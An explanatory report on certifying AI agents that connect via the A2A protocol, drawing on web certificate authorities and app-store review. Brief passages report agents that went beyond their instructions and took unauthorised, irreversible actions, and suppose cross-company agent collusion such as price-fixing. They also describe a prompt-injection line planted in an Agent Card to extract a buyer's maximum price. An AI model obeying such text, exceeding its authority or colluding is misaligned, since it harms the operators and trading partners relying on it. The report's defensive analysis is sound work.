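# Certifying AI agents to connect with one another: who decides, what is tested and what is monitored

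## What happens when one AI agent connects to another?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as calling online services or paying for things, with limited human supervision. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. Companies now want their agents to deal with other companies' agents, for example by asking for a price, booking a delivery or passing on part of a job. For a while, each connection needed its own custom code. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes engineers in supply chain and finance redoing that work for each new vendor.

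Agent2Agent, or A2A, is an open protocol meant to replace the custom code. Google published it in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A that August. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), dates the final text of the first stable version to 12 March 2026. In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation's arm for agent standards.

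Two agents that share a protocol can exchange work even if their operators don't know each other. But the protocol doesn't establish whether either operator should do business with the other. The person, company or agent that has to decide this is called the relying party. One proposal for helping the relying party is to have a third party certify agents before they connect. This requires deciding who certifies agents, what they test and what they monitor afterwards. Going through one connection in detail helps show what a certifier could add.

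### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent needs a quote for 400 pump valves from a supplier's agent. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets the rules for their exchange, in which the purchasing agent is the client and the supplier's agent is the server.

The purchasing agent first has to find a supplier. If it already has the supplier's web domain, it looks for a file called agent-card.json at a fixed place on that domain. Otherwise, the operator can enter a location by hand, or the agent can query a catalogue of agents. A2A does not come with a catalogue, but several groups want to provide one. The *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes search services that index agents much as search engines index web pages. The proposed Agent Name Service is a directory modelled on the internet's domain name system.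 In April 2026, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) still listed registries as future work.

The file, called the Agent Card, contains the agent's name, a description, a version number, a list of skills, the addresses that accept requests and, usually, the permitted ways of logging in. The client uses the first listed address whose format it supports. The supplier wrote everything in the card. Other agents read the skills when choosing where to send work, so Ghumare advises developers to treat the sample requests listed there more like product copy than documentation.

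Each side now checks the other. The purchasing agent should check the server's digital certificate, a signed file that binds a cryptographic key to a name, here the supplier's domain, just as a browser does when it opens a shop's website. The agent also has to present a credential that the supplier accepts, such as a secret key or an access token. A2A does not cover how the agent gets this credential. For example, someone at the manufacturer may have opened an account with the supplier months ago. The agent attaches the credential to every request, and the server must check it every time.

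The purchasing agent then sends a message requesting a quote for 400 valves of a certain type. The supplier's server opens a task, the protocol's unit of work, with an identifier and a state. If the message left out the delivery date, the state changes to "input required" and the purchasing agent sends the date under the same identifier. The task can also pause as "authorization required" when the supplier's agent needs a permission it does not have, such as a human's approval for an irreversible step. The purchasing agent can handle that request itself or pass it up to whoever gave it the job. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If it completed, the server returns the quote as an "artifact".

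The purchasing agent receives a card, a task identifier, a series of states and a result, but never the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan. Ghumare treats this opacity as the constraint that shaped the whole protocol. Few suppliers would connect if doing so exposed how they set prices. But the opacity also means that the buyer has to get any evidence about what happens inside the supplier's agent from somewhere other than the connection.

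### What MCP does, and how widely people use the two protocols

To produce the quote, the supplier's agent has to look up stock and prices. It would probably do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an AI model to tools and data sources. MCP is for using a tool, such as the price database, which only answers queries, while A2A is for handing work to another agent that decides how to do it. One agent commonly uses both in a single task, and the buyer sees only the A2A exchange.

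MCP has the larger published numbers. Anthropic, the AI company that created MCP, reported over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's main software kits in late July 2026, four times as many as at the start of the year (*Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). In September, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) put the figure at close to half a billion.

Official figures for A2A mostly count the organisations that support it. The Linux Foundation reported more than 150 in April 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier, and the Agentic AI Foundation also gave "over 150" in August. The Agentic AI Foundation's own membership grew faster, from fewer than 40 organisations in December 2025 to more than 250 by August, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

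None of these figures counts agents or connections between strangers. Downloads include machines automatically reinstalling the same software, and an organisation can support a standard without running much on it. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared announcements with downloads and programming activity across the competing protocols, and found that the heavily announced protocols were often not the widely used ones.

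According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei already uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant in its operating system, with agents inside apps, and the large cloud platforms of Google, Microsoft and Amazon all support the protocol. A phone maker's assistant talking to an app on the same phone is a fairly easy case. A purchasing agent that meets an unknown supplier is a harder case and the one that most needs certification.

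### Five questions inside "trusted agent"

If the supplier's IT manager asks whether the manufacturer's purchasing agent is "trusted", the question could mean at least five things: whether the agent can communicate using the protocol, who it is, who is responsible for it, what it is allowed to do, and how it behaves. The manager can infer very little about the others from a good answer to one of these.

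Whether an agent speaks the protocol is the easiest thing to establish. A conformance test checks that software follows a protocol's specification. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide, notes that the A2A project maintains a testing kit alongside its software kits for six programming languages. Protocol failures also tend to be noticed without a test. For example, a client on the older version 0.3 that calls an agent supporting only 1.0 gets an error message immediately, but a fraudster's agent can conform perfectly to the specification.

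Identity is harder, partly because A2A makes the strongest check optional. Under the A2A specification, an operator "MAY" sign its Agent Card, and a client "SHOULD" verify at least one signature before trusting a card. In internet standards, "MAY" leaves a free choice and "SHOULD" allows exceptions. According to *card signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, someone who tampers with an unsigned card can redirect requests to another machine, remove a login requirement or add skills that the real agent lacks. A signature also stays with the card when someone copies it into a catalogue, whereas the server's digital certificate protects only the live connection.

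A signed card can still be fake. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The specification lets the signature include a link to that public key, so an impostor could write a card in the supplier's name, sign it with their own private key and link to the matching public key, and the signature would pass the check. The signature is useful only if the client already has a reason to believe the key belongs to the real supplier. Signed cards also protect only the client. A2A requires servers to publish cards but has no similar requirement for clients, so the supplier may have only the purchasing agent's credential to go on.

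An agent's card has a field for the provider's name and website, but the field is optional in both the specification and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They are promoting a legal registry of their own design, so they have an interest in the gap being wide. They seem to be right on this narrow point, though, since an operator can publish a complete and valid card without naming any company. One request can also involve several parties. In an example from API7's *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a coordinating service logs in under its own identity while acting for one user at one of its customers.

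A valid login shows that the request came with the manufacturer's credential, but not that the manufacturer authorized this agent to buy 400 valves rather than 40, or to spend more than £5,000. Such limits are set through delegation, in which a person or agent grants limited authority to another agent. The specification requires every server to run an authorization check on every request, but lets each operator decide what to check. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an agent-infrastructure project that Cisco started, narrows the question to what an agent may do at a given moment for a particular task. There is no agreed way to answer it. Edwards, who runs two digital identity companies, wrote in December 2026 that messaging and tool access had largely settled on A2A and MCP, while identity and delegation still had many competing approaches and no clear winner.

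The last question is how the agent behaves, which A2A does not check. The skills listed on an agent's card are the operator's own account of what it is likely to do well. An agent with a verified name, a solvent owner and a sensible spending limit can still misread a part number or order the same valves twice. Someone has to test the agent or watch it work to find out how often it makes such mistakes.

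### The harms that certification is meant to reduce

Impersonation is the most familiar of these risks. *Safeguarding AI Agents*, from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, warns of attackers who clone or mimic legitimate agents. In the valve example, a fake supplier would collect deposits for goods that do not exist. Better identity checks directly address this risk.

They do much less about agents that exceed their authority, because such an agent does belong to the manufacturer and has logged in. Blycha and colleagues point to published incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions and took unauthorised, irreversible actions. They also report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

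A third harm is that hostile text can hijack an agent. A language model reads its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in the material can act as an instruction. Palo Alto Networks warns that the Agent Card can carry such text. A dishonest supplier could add a line to its card's description telling any agent that reads it to disclose the buyer's maximum price. Signing the card would not prevent this, since the signature would only confirm that the supplier wrote the line.

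Faults can also spread from agent to agent. Suppose the supplier's agent hands the shipping to a carrier's agent but gives the wrong weight. The carrier's agent then books the wrong lorry, and the purchasing agent accepts a delivery date that nobody can meet. Credentials can travel along such chains too, and the specification warns that sending them inside messages exposes them to every agent on the way. Blycha and colleagues argue that such risks compound when agents work across several organisations. They also suggest that agents from different companies could cooperate towards a shared goal by unlawful means such as price-fixing. A certifier that tests agents one at a time could pass every agent involved.

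### Certification and the words around it

Suppose the supplier will normally deal only with purchasing agents that an independent testing company has approved. The testing company runs the manufacturer's agent through several hundred mock purchases, finds that it kept to its spending limit, and issues a statement to that effect. Certification is a third party's statement, like this one, that an agent or its operator has met stated requirements. How useful it is depends on those requirements, and keeping to a spending limit in mock purchases covers only a small part of the five questions.

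The supplier may not know whether the testing company is competent, so a higher body, such as a national authority that inspects testing companies, can approve the company as a certifier. This approval is called accreditation.

The supplier must still decide for itself whether to let this particular agent connect, and this decision is called admission. It might turn away a certified agent because the manufacturer has not paid its last three bills, or admit an uncertified one it has dealt with for years.

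"Certification" already has another meaning in this field. In September 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation launched what it calls the first official certification for MCP, a two-hour multiple-choice exam for engineers and other professionals. The exam tests a person's knowledge of the protocol and does not cover any agents they later build.

A digital certificate binds a key to a name and carries no information about the holder's conduct. It is easy to confuse with a certifier's findings, which might well also come in a digitally signed file. A fraudulent valve supplier can therefore get a valid digital certificate for its own domain, and the purchasing agent's check of that certificate will succeed.

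## How do browsers decide which websites' certificates to trust?

The fraudulent supplier's valid certificate comes from the web's public key infrastructure (PKI), the system of keys, digital certificates, issuers and rules that browsers use to check the names of websites. The web PKI has helped strangers' computers connect since the 1990s, and several of the identity schemes proposed for agents build on it. It has separate entry requirements for websites and for the certificate authorities (CAs) that issue their certificates. A website gets a certificate almost automatically once it shows that it controls its domain. A CA has to pass yearly audits and account publicly for its mistakes, and browser makers can stop trusting its certificates.

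### From a key pair to the browser's check

The valve supplier's server first generates a private key and the matching public key. The private key never leaves the server, which can prove it holds the key by signing something with it.

The supplier then asks a CA for a certificate that binds the public key to its domain. The CA has to check that the supplier controls that domain. It usually gives the supplier a random string and looks for it in a file on the website or in the domain's public records. Prosody, a chat-server software project, describes the certificate as proof of this check that the server can show to others. Software can handle the whole exchange, and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, issues certificates for free.

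The certificate contains the domain, the public key, an expiry date and the permitted uses. The CA keeps its most valuable key, the root key, offline. It uses the root key to sign a certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key to sign the supplier's certificate. The root certificate at the top of this chain is signed only with its own key, so no higher authority vouches for it. A browser accepts it because the browser's maker put it on a list called a root store.

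When a buyer opens the site, the server sends its own certificate and the intermediate one. The browser checks that the domain matches the address, that the certificates are in date, that each signature is valid and that the chain ends at a root in its store. The server also has to sign something new with its private key, because anyone can copy the certificate. If any check fails, the browser shows the buyer a warning page.

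A purchasing agent's software makes the same checks, often with a root store that the agent's operator didn't choose. DigiCert (2025), a large CA, points out that many Linux systems rely on Mozilla's security software, so when Mozilla distrusts a CA, this also affects system updates and other automated processes. A decision Mozilla makes for its Firefox users can therefore change which servers an agent connects to.

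### Who admits the certificate authorities

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of CAs and browser makers, sets the common rules. Its Baseline Requirements include how a CA checks domains and when it must revoke a certificate (withdraw it before it expires). Changing them requires support from two-thirds of the CAs that vote and a majority of the browser makers that vote. Thirty CAs and four browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) took part in the vote on the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025).

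Those four organisations, not the Forum, decide which CAs a browser accepts. They do so through their root programs, and they can demand more than the Forum does. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires an applicant to have generated its root key within the past five years and to have completed at least one full audit by a qualified auditor. Full audits must then take place at least every 365 days while the root stays in the store. The CA must publicly report every breach of the rules, however harmless it seems, and cannot assume that trust will pass to a buyer if it sells the business. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a place, because Google also weighs the root's value to Chrome's users against the risk of keeping it.

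Admitting a certificate authority (CA) is slow. In June 2025, Mozilla had 29 requests for inclusion, and 22 were still at the stage of supplying or verifying information (Mozilla, 2025). Rule breaches by CAs that have already been admitted are routine. In the incident reports open between October 2023 and February 2024, Mozilla (2024) counted 19 cases of faulty certificates of the types that name an organisation, and nine cases of certificates being revoked late.

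Websites pay the CA, and the CA pays its auditor. Browser makers have a reason to be strict, because they are the only gatekeepers here whose own users are harmed by false certificates. They aren't neutral, though, because Google also runs a CA.

### Why one weak CA endangers every site

Any CA in the root store can issue a certificate for any domain. Even if the valve supplier picks the most careful CA, a buyer's browser will also accept a certificate in the supplier's name from any other CA in the store. A domain's owner can publish a record naming the CAs allowed to issue for it, and CAs have to check that record, but an intruder who controls a CA can skip the check.

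Suppose a browser trusts 50 CAs, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The chance that none of them has a serious failure that year is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, so the chance of at least one is 39.5%. Halving either the risk per CA, to 0.5%, or the number of CAs, to 25, would reduce this to about 22%.

The 1% figure is invented, and real failures are not fully independent, because CAs use some of the same software and face some of the same attackers. The intruder who broke into the Dutch CA DigiNotar in 2011 left a signature that had also appeared after a break-in at another CA, Comodo, in March of that year.

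Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), from the security company Fox-IT, reconstructed the DigiNotar case for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. An intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network that held the CA servers on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates. One was valid for any web address ending in google.com, and in August an attacker used it to intercept the traffic of Google's users. The investigators counted 298,140 affected IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

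DigiNotar noticed rogue certificates on 19 July, revoked the ones it found and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. It had missed the Google certificate, which did not appear in its records. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google help forum about a warning from Chrome. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own certificates, so it rejected a certificate that the ordinary checks would have accepted. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that still trusted the company did the same. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

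*DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), Fox-IT's interim report, mentions a security firm that had regularly tested and audited DigiNotar. Yet Fox-IT found that one user name and a weak password opened all the CA servers. The public web servers ran outdated software, and the servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection. The CA servers were in a physically well-protected room, but the intruder did not need to enter it. Regular audits had not prevented these fairly basic faults at a company that browsers around the world trusted.

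### How public logs expose bad certificates

Google's engineers designed Certificate Transparency so that a certificate authority could no longer issue a usable certificate in secret. It relies on transparency logs, public records that anyone can add to but nobody can alter without detection. Each log condenses all its entries into one short value, which changes if someone edits or deletes an old entry. Outsiders keep the earlier values and can use them to check that entries have only been added since.

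Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a nearly final version to a log. The log returns a signed timestamp, which the CA attaches to the certificate. Chrome rejects certificates without these timestamps, and since 15 June 2026 Google's policy has also required CAs to log certificates before issuing them. Companies can search the logs for certificates in their own names. With this system in place in 2011, Google could have found the rogue certificate weeks before the Gmail user did. But logging a certificate doesn't stop anyone from using it. Someone still has to find the entry, recognise the problem and get the CA or the browser makers to act.

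This happened to Symantec, then one of the largest CAs. According to *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* (2018), the company issued about 2,600 certificates in September 2015 that nobody had requested, including some for google.com. In response, Google made Symantec log all its certificates. *The start of the end for Symantec cert trust on Google's Chrome* (2017) reports that Andrew Ayer, an outside researcher, found 108 more improper certificates in January 2017.

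The Chrome team then questioned Symantec for two months. In March 2017 Google wrote that an initial count of 127 bad certificates had grown to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates through its systems without proper supervision. Symantec said that the 30,000 figure was untrue, that the correct number was 127, and that no consumer had been harmed.

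Symantec issued too many certificates for browser makers to drop it in a week. In January 2015, it had accounted for more than 30% of all valid certificates. The Chrome team argued that sudden removal would cause so many warnings that people would learn to ignore them, and that users would blame the browser. A website owner on the same mailing list objected that even gradual removal would hurt tens of thousands of innocent bystanders, and another participant replied that those bystanders should blame Symantec.

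*Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) spread the removal over about a year. Chrome would not accept certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017. In April 2018 it would stop trusting those issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 nearly all the rest. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert instead of rebuilding it. The last step came 21 months after the first public report, whereas DigiNotar had lost most browsers' trust within six days of the forum post. Removing a certifier quickly is very disruptive when many websites depend on it.

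### How Entrust lost its place without a break-in

The CA Entrust lost Chrome's trust in 2024 over its handling of paperwork errors. The largest error listed in Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) affected about 26,668 extended-validation certificates, for which a CA also checks the company behind the website. The certificates lacked a required link to the document that describes the CA's practices. Entrust had five days to revoke them, but at first it kept issuing more like them. It also argued that the missing link had no effect on security and proposed changing the rule. By 1 May it had revoked 55% of the certificates.

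Entrust's customers were part of the problem, since a CA that enforces the rules promptly may annoy the people who pay it. An update in Mozilla's *Entrust* incident thread reported that 311 of 944 customer accounts had replaced all their faulty certificates and had the old ones revoked. In an earlier incident, Entrust had named eight customers who resisted quick revocation, for reasons such as a year-end freeze on system changes.

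Feisty Duck's *Entrust in Trouble* describes the incidents as mostly small technical problems that a standard check just before issuing a certificate could have prevented. The browser makers were more concerned that problems kept recurring. In May 2024 Mozilla demanded a plan with measurable targets and reminded Entrust that it had already promised faster remedies in 2020. The next month, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Writing for Entrust, Wilkinson (2024) called Google's decision disappointing in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, but said the company understood what had led to it.

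Chrome rejected Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024 but kept accepting older ones until they expired. This gave websites time to find another certificate authority, and it was possible only because nobody suspected that existing certificates were held by impostors. Chrome's approach wouldn't have worked after DigiNotar was hacked, because no one could tell the real certificates from the rogue ones.

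No auditor raised the alarm in any of the three cases. A Gmail user raised it about DigiNotar and an independent researcher about Symantec, while Entrust learned of its missing links from Ryan Dickson, who works on Chrome.

### Why revocation works badly and certificates now expire sooner

Even when a CA revokes a certificate promptly, browsers still need a way to detect the revocation. A browser can download a list of revoked certificates or query the CA's status server about the certificate it is checking. Lists get long and go out of date. Queries take time and reveal to the CA which site someone is visiting. A page that loads material from many domains can trigger dozens of queries, according to the CA/Browser Forum's ballot.

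Sometimes a CA's status server doesn't answer when a browser asks whether a certificate has been revoked. If browsers then refused to connect, every fault at that server would cause an outage for all of the CA's websites, so browser makers often let the connection go ahead. The check then fails in the case that matters most, because an attacker who can intercept someone's traffic can usually block the query too.

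A status server can also give the wrong answer. DigiNotar's server replied "good" when asked about a certificate it had no record of, which was normal under the technical standard of the time, so the intruder's unrecorded certificates passed. On 1 September 2011 the company changed the server to treat every unknown certificate as revoked.

A browser can check a certificate's expiry date without a query, because the date is in the certificate and the browser needs only a clock. This was one of the main arguments for shorter lifetimes in the 2025 ballot. Apple proposed the change, and all four browser makers supported it. Among CAs, 25 voted for it, five abstained and none opposed it. According to *47 day certificates*, a guide updated in November 2026, the maximum lifetime fell from 398 to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. A CA may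 now reuse a domain check for many months, but by 2029 the limit will be ten days.

If a thief steals a private key at a random point in the certificate's life, the certificate has on average half its lifetime left, which is 199 days under the old limit and less than 24 under the new one. The DigiNotar intruder's rogue Google certificate dated from 10 July and was valid until it was revoked on 29 August, 50 days later. The new 47-day limit would have ended it only three days sooner.

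Much shorter lifetimes are already possible. Let's Encrypt (2026) switched one of its optional certificate types to 45 days in May 2026, and webhosting.today's *Let's Encrypt changes its root certificates on May 13* (2026) reports that the CA has offered 160-hour certificates to everyone since January. A rogue 160-hour certificate would have expired in mid-July 2011, well before the mass interception began on 4 August. Renewing every few days is practical only with software, and Google will require CAs to support automated renewal from March 2027.

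### What the certificate does not prove

A certificate based only on control of a domain is called domain-validated. It shows that the applicant controlled the domain when the CA checked. A fraudster who registers a misspelling of the valve supplier's domain can pass the same check. The certificate doesn't establish that a registered company runs the site, that it has valves to sell or that its server is free of intruders. A former owner may also still hold a valid certificate after selling the domain.

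Extended validation was supposed to fill part of this gap. The CA verified the company's legal identity, and browsers showed its name in green next to the address. But the check was only as reliable as the CA that did it. The intruder at DigiNotar also misused the company's extended-validation CA, and HTML Goodies' *Google Chrome to Distrust Symantec-Issued Web Certificates* (2017) reports that Symantec had issued an extended-validation certificate for google.com that Google had not requested.

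The green company name also helped only if people noticed it. When Google proposed removing it from the websites of Symantec's customers in 2017, the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group, expected most users to ignore or miss the change. In 2019 Chrome and Firefox moved the company name for all sites from the address bar to a panel that opens with a click. CAs still sell these certificates, as Entrust's 26,668 show, but most visitors never see the difference.

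Extended validation might be more useful to agents than it was to shoppers, because an agent could read the company name on every connection. The name would help the manufacturer find out whom to sue if its valves didn't arrive, but not predict whether they would.

### When both sides need a certificate

The certificates described so far identify the server. In the valve purchase, the supplier also needs to know who is connecting, and under A2A it has to rely on whatever credential the purchasing agent presents. One remedy is mutual TLS. TLS encrypts web connections, and in the mutual version both sides present a certificate. Until recently, Let's Encrypt marked its free certificates as valid for clients as well as servers, so one certificate could serve both purposes.

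Google's rules are ending the use of website certificates to identify clients. In February 2025, Chrome's policy began to restrict the roots in its store to a single purpose, identifying servers, as Ristić explains in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*. From 15 June 2026, the current version lets Google phase out CA hierarchies that break the new rules. Website certificates issued from 15 March 2027 must be marked for server use only. Let's Encrypt moved sooner, setting 8 July 2026 as the last date for certificates that also work for clients in *Ending TLS Client Authentication Certificate Support in 2026* (2025).

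Client certificates are still allowed, and Google's policy states that it doesn't apply to them. But from 15 March 2027, CAs will no longer be allowed to issue them under the roots that Chrome trusts. New ones will have to come from a separate hierarchy that the server's operator has chosen to accept.

Operators of chat servers have already faced this problem. Servers that use XMPP, an open messaging protocol, connect to one another much as A2A agents do, and each sometimes acts as the client. The Prosody project warned that servers with the new certificates might have trouble connecting to some others.

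Network operators argued about the change on a mailing list in May 2025. One wanted to keep using public certificates between organisations and feared a fragmented "shadow" system of CAs. John (2025) asked why two sides that know each other "need a public CA" at all. The organisation that runs the server can sign its clients' certificates itself. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly advises its customers to issue agents' certificates from a private CA and require mutual TLS between agents.

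John's answer works if the manufacturer already has an account with the supplier. If the two are strangers, the supplier has no reason to trust a certificate from the manufacturer's private CA. Browser makers solved this problem for servers by deciding which CAs to trust, but Google has now made clear that it won't do the same for clients.

An industry could run its own admission system, such as the separate public key infrastructure (PKI) for finance that DigiCert (2025) describes. An agent can also prove its domain without a client certificate. The manufacturer publishes the agent's public key on its website, the agent signs its requests, and the supplier fetches the key over an ordinary web connection to check the signatures. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes giving each agent a public server certificate and a private identity certificate.

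With any of these methods, the supplier learns which company or domain the purchasing agent belongs to, but not whether the manufacturer allowed the agent to spend £5,000. *AIC Certificate* (2026), a draft internet standard for agent certificates, notes that existing certificates leave such permissions out on purpose, so whoever relies on the certificate has to check them separately.

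## What does app-store review catch, and what does it miss?

Unlike certificate authorities, which don't inspect the software behind a website, Apple and Google inspect apps before offering them in their stores. They also keep some control over the apps afterwards. Their review is the closest large-scale precedent for testing agents before they connect.

### How an app gets into a store

Suppose the valve supplier writes a phone app for placing orders. The supplier first has to register as a developer and prove its identity. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), Apple turned down more than 138,000 developer enrolments in 2025. Google has verified the developers on its store, Google Play, since 2023.

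The supplier signs the app with a private key so that phones can detect later changes to the file. On an iPhone, the signature must trace back to Apple, which acts as its own certificate authority. Android accepts keys that developers generate themselves and mainly uses the signature to check that an update comes from the same source as the original app. Neither signature shows that the code is harmless.

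Review then combines software and people. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and its AI models help human reviewers find malicious patterns. Apple uses AI to compare apps with one another and to flag suspicious changes in updates. Its reviewers rejected 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates in 2025.

If the supplier's app later turns out to be harmful, either company can remove it from the store. That stops new downloads but normally leaves the copies already on people's phones. Google can act on many of those copies through Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, which can warn the owner or disable the app. On Macs, Apple can revoke the developer's signing certificate, which stops the app from opening.

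### What the annual figures measure

The latest totals come from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* and Google's yearly safety review. Google's earlier totals come from Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*.

| Store and year | Submissions reviewed | Rejected or blocked | Developer accounts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2025 | 9,100,620 | 2,093,244 | 193,035 |
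| Google Play, 2025 | no figure given | 1.75 million | 80,000 |
| Google Play, 2024 | no figure given | 2.36 million | 158,000 |
| Google Play, 2023 | no figure given | 2.28 million | 333,000 |

Apple reviewed about 25,000 submissions a day and rejected 23% of them. Most of the rejections had little to do with crime. About 1.35 million were for breaking Apple's "performance" rules, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished apps, and 151,159 were for breaking the safety rules. One submission can break several rules. Apple approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected, so a rejection is often just a request to fix something.

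Google's totals have fallen, which Google takes as a sign that its defences discourage bad developers. That may well be right, but the totals would also fall if bad developers got better at disguising their apps. Suppose they submit 100,000 bad apps one year and reviewers catch 95% of them, so 5,000 get through. The next year they submit only 50,000, but disguise them better, and reviewers catch 80%. Rejections fall from 95,000 to 40,000, while the number of bad apps that get through doubles to 10,000. To find out how much harm gets through, someone has to examine the apps that passed.

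### Bad apps that passed

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021) analyzed a security company's records of 7.9 million apps on 12 million Android devices, collected between June and September 2019. Between 10% and 24% of the devices had encountered at least one unwanted app, a category that includes malware and lesser nuisances such as aggressive advertising software. Google Play reviews its apps, yet it was the source of 67% of unwanted installations. It was also the source of 87% of all installations, so an app from Google Play was less likely to be unwanted than an app from elsewhere. The data are old, and the labels depend on antivirus software, which makes mistakes.

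Some developers get an ordinary game or utility approved, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and then change it to commit fraud. Apple reports that it removed nearly 59,000 such apps in 2025, from a store of about 2.2 million. That count includes only the cases Apple found.

### How an approved app can change

Review covers one version of an app at one time. Most apps fetch content from a server whenever someone opens them, and the developer can change that content without submitting an update. The server might send a calculator during review and a fake investment site a month later, while the app and its valid signature stay the same.

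Wang, Lu and colleagues showed in *Jekyll on iOS* (2013) that even the code on the phone can acquire new behaviour. They wrote an app with deliberate security flaws, and Apple approved it. They then attacked the app over the internet, on devices they controlled, and used the flaws to run pieces of the approved code in a new order. This let the app take photos and send emails and text messages without the owner noticing. Reviewers couldn't have found the harmful sequence of steps because it didn't exist when Apple reviewed the app.

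Software that changes after review is an even clearer problem with voice assistants. A skill for Alexa, Amazon's assistant, usually runs on a server rather than on the user's device. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 90,194 Alexa skills that found weak vetting and changes to the server software after approval.

The manufacturer's purchasing agent resembles an Alexa skill more than a phone app, because it runs where the supplier can't see it. The manufacturer could replace the agent's model, or delete the instruction to stay under £5,000, without changing the Agent Card. The AI company that provides the model might also update the model without any action by the manufacturer. A certifier would need some way to learn about such changes and a rule for retesting after them.

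A phone's operating system limits the damage an app can do by keeping apps apart from one another and asking the owner before an app uses the camera or reads the contacts. These limits still apply after an app changes, though the Jekyll app carried out many malicious actions within them. For a purchasing agent, the equivalent would be a spending limit that the supplier or a bank enforces, whatever the agent's current instructions are.

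### Notarization and developer verification

Full review is expensive, and both companies have lighter checks for software from outside their stores. Apple's check for Mac software is called notarization. A developer uploads a program, Apple's software scans it for known malware and signing errors, and Apple issues a "ticket" if it finds none. The Mac checks for that ticket when someone first opens the program. Nobody at Apple judges whether the program is useful, honest or well made.

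The scan can miss ordinary malware. In August 2020 the security researcher Patrick Wardle reported that Apple had notarized Shlayer, a common malicious program for Macs. Apple revoked the attackers' certificate, but within days they were distributing newly notarized copies. In the European Union, where competition rules forced Apple to allow other iPhone app stores, it also notarizes the apps from those stores and adds a limited human review.

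Google's lighter check, developer verification, confirms who a developer is and has them register each app, but doesn't review what the app contains. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, compares it to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening. The aim is to stop developers from returning under another name just after Google has removed their malware. Frey, a Google vice-president, reports over 50 times more malware from sources on the open internet than on Google Play, but doesn't explain how Google counted.

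Frey's original timetable required every app on certified Android devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand to come from a verified developer by September 2026. The rules took effect there on 30 September, but only for participating stores (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) lists seven such stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. According to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026), Google will extend the rules to all countries from January 2027 and, over several months, to every source of apps.

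Developers and users can get around the requirement in several ways. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government ID. Experienced users can install unregistered apps with a developer tool that connects the phone to a computer, or through an "advanced flow", a series of extra steps meant to disrupt scams in which a caller talks someone into installing malware. Google says that registered apps already make up over 99% of Android installations, so the rule will affect few ordinary ones. Its effect on fraud is harder to predict, because a criminal can pay someone else to register.

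An agent network could copy either scheme, but identity verification would be easier to copy because it doesn't depend on the agent staying the same. Like extended validation for websites, it would help mainly after a bad order, by letting the network ban the operator.

### What directories of agent tools check

The official MCP Registry lists servers that give AI models access to tools and data. Before listing a server, it checks that the publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain on which the server's name is based, much like the check for a domain-validated certificate. It leaves security scanning of the server's code to others. Under the registry's *Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers.

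Look-alike names can pass this check, as they can for websites. Singh's *The State of MCP Registries* finds that they remain a problem and argues for a smaller, vetted registry built on top of the official one. Singh writes for a security company that would benefit from such a registry, but the official registry's maintainers openly acknowledge this gap in the check.

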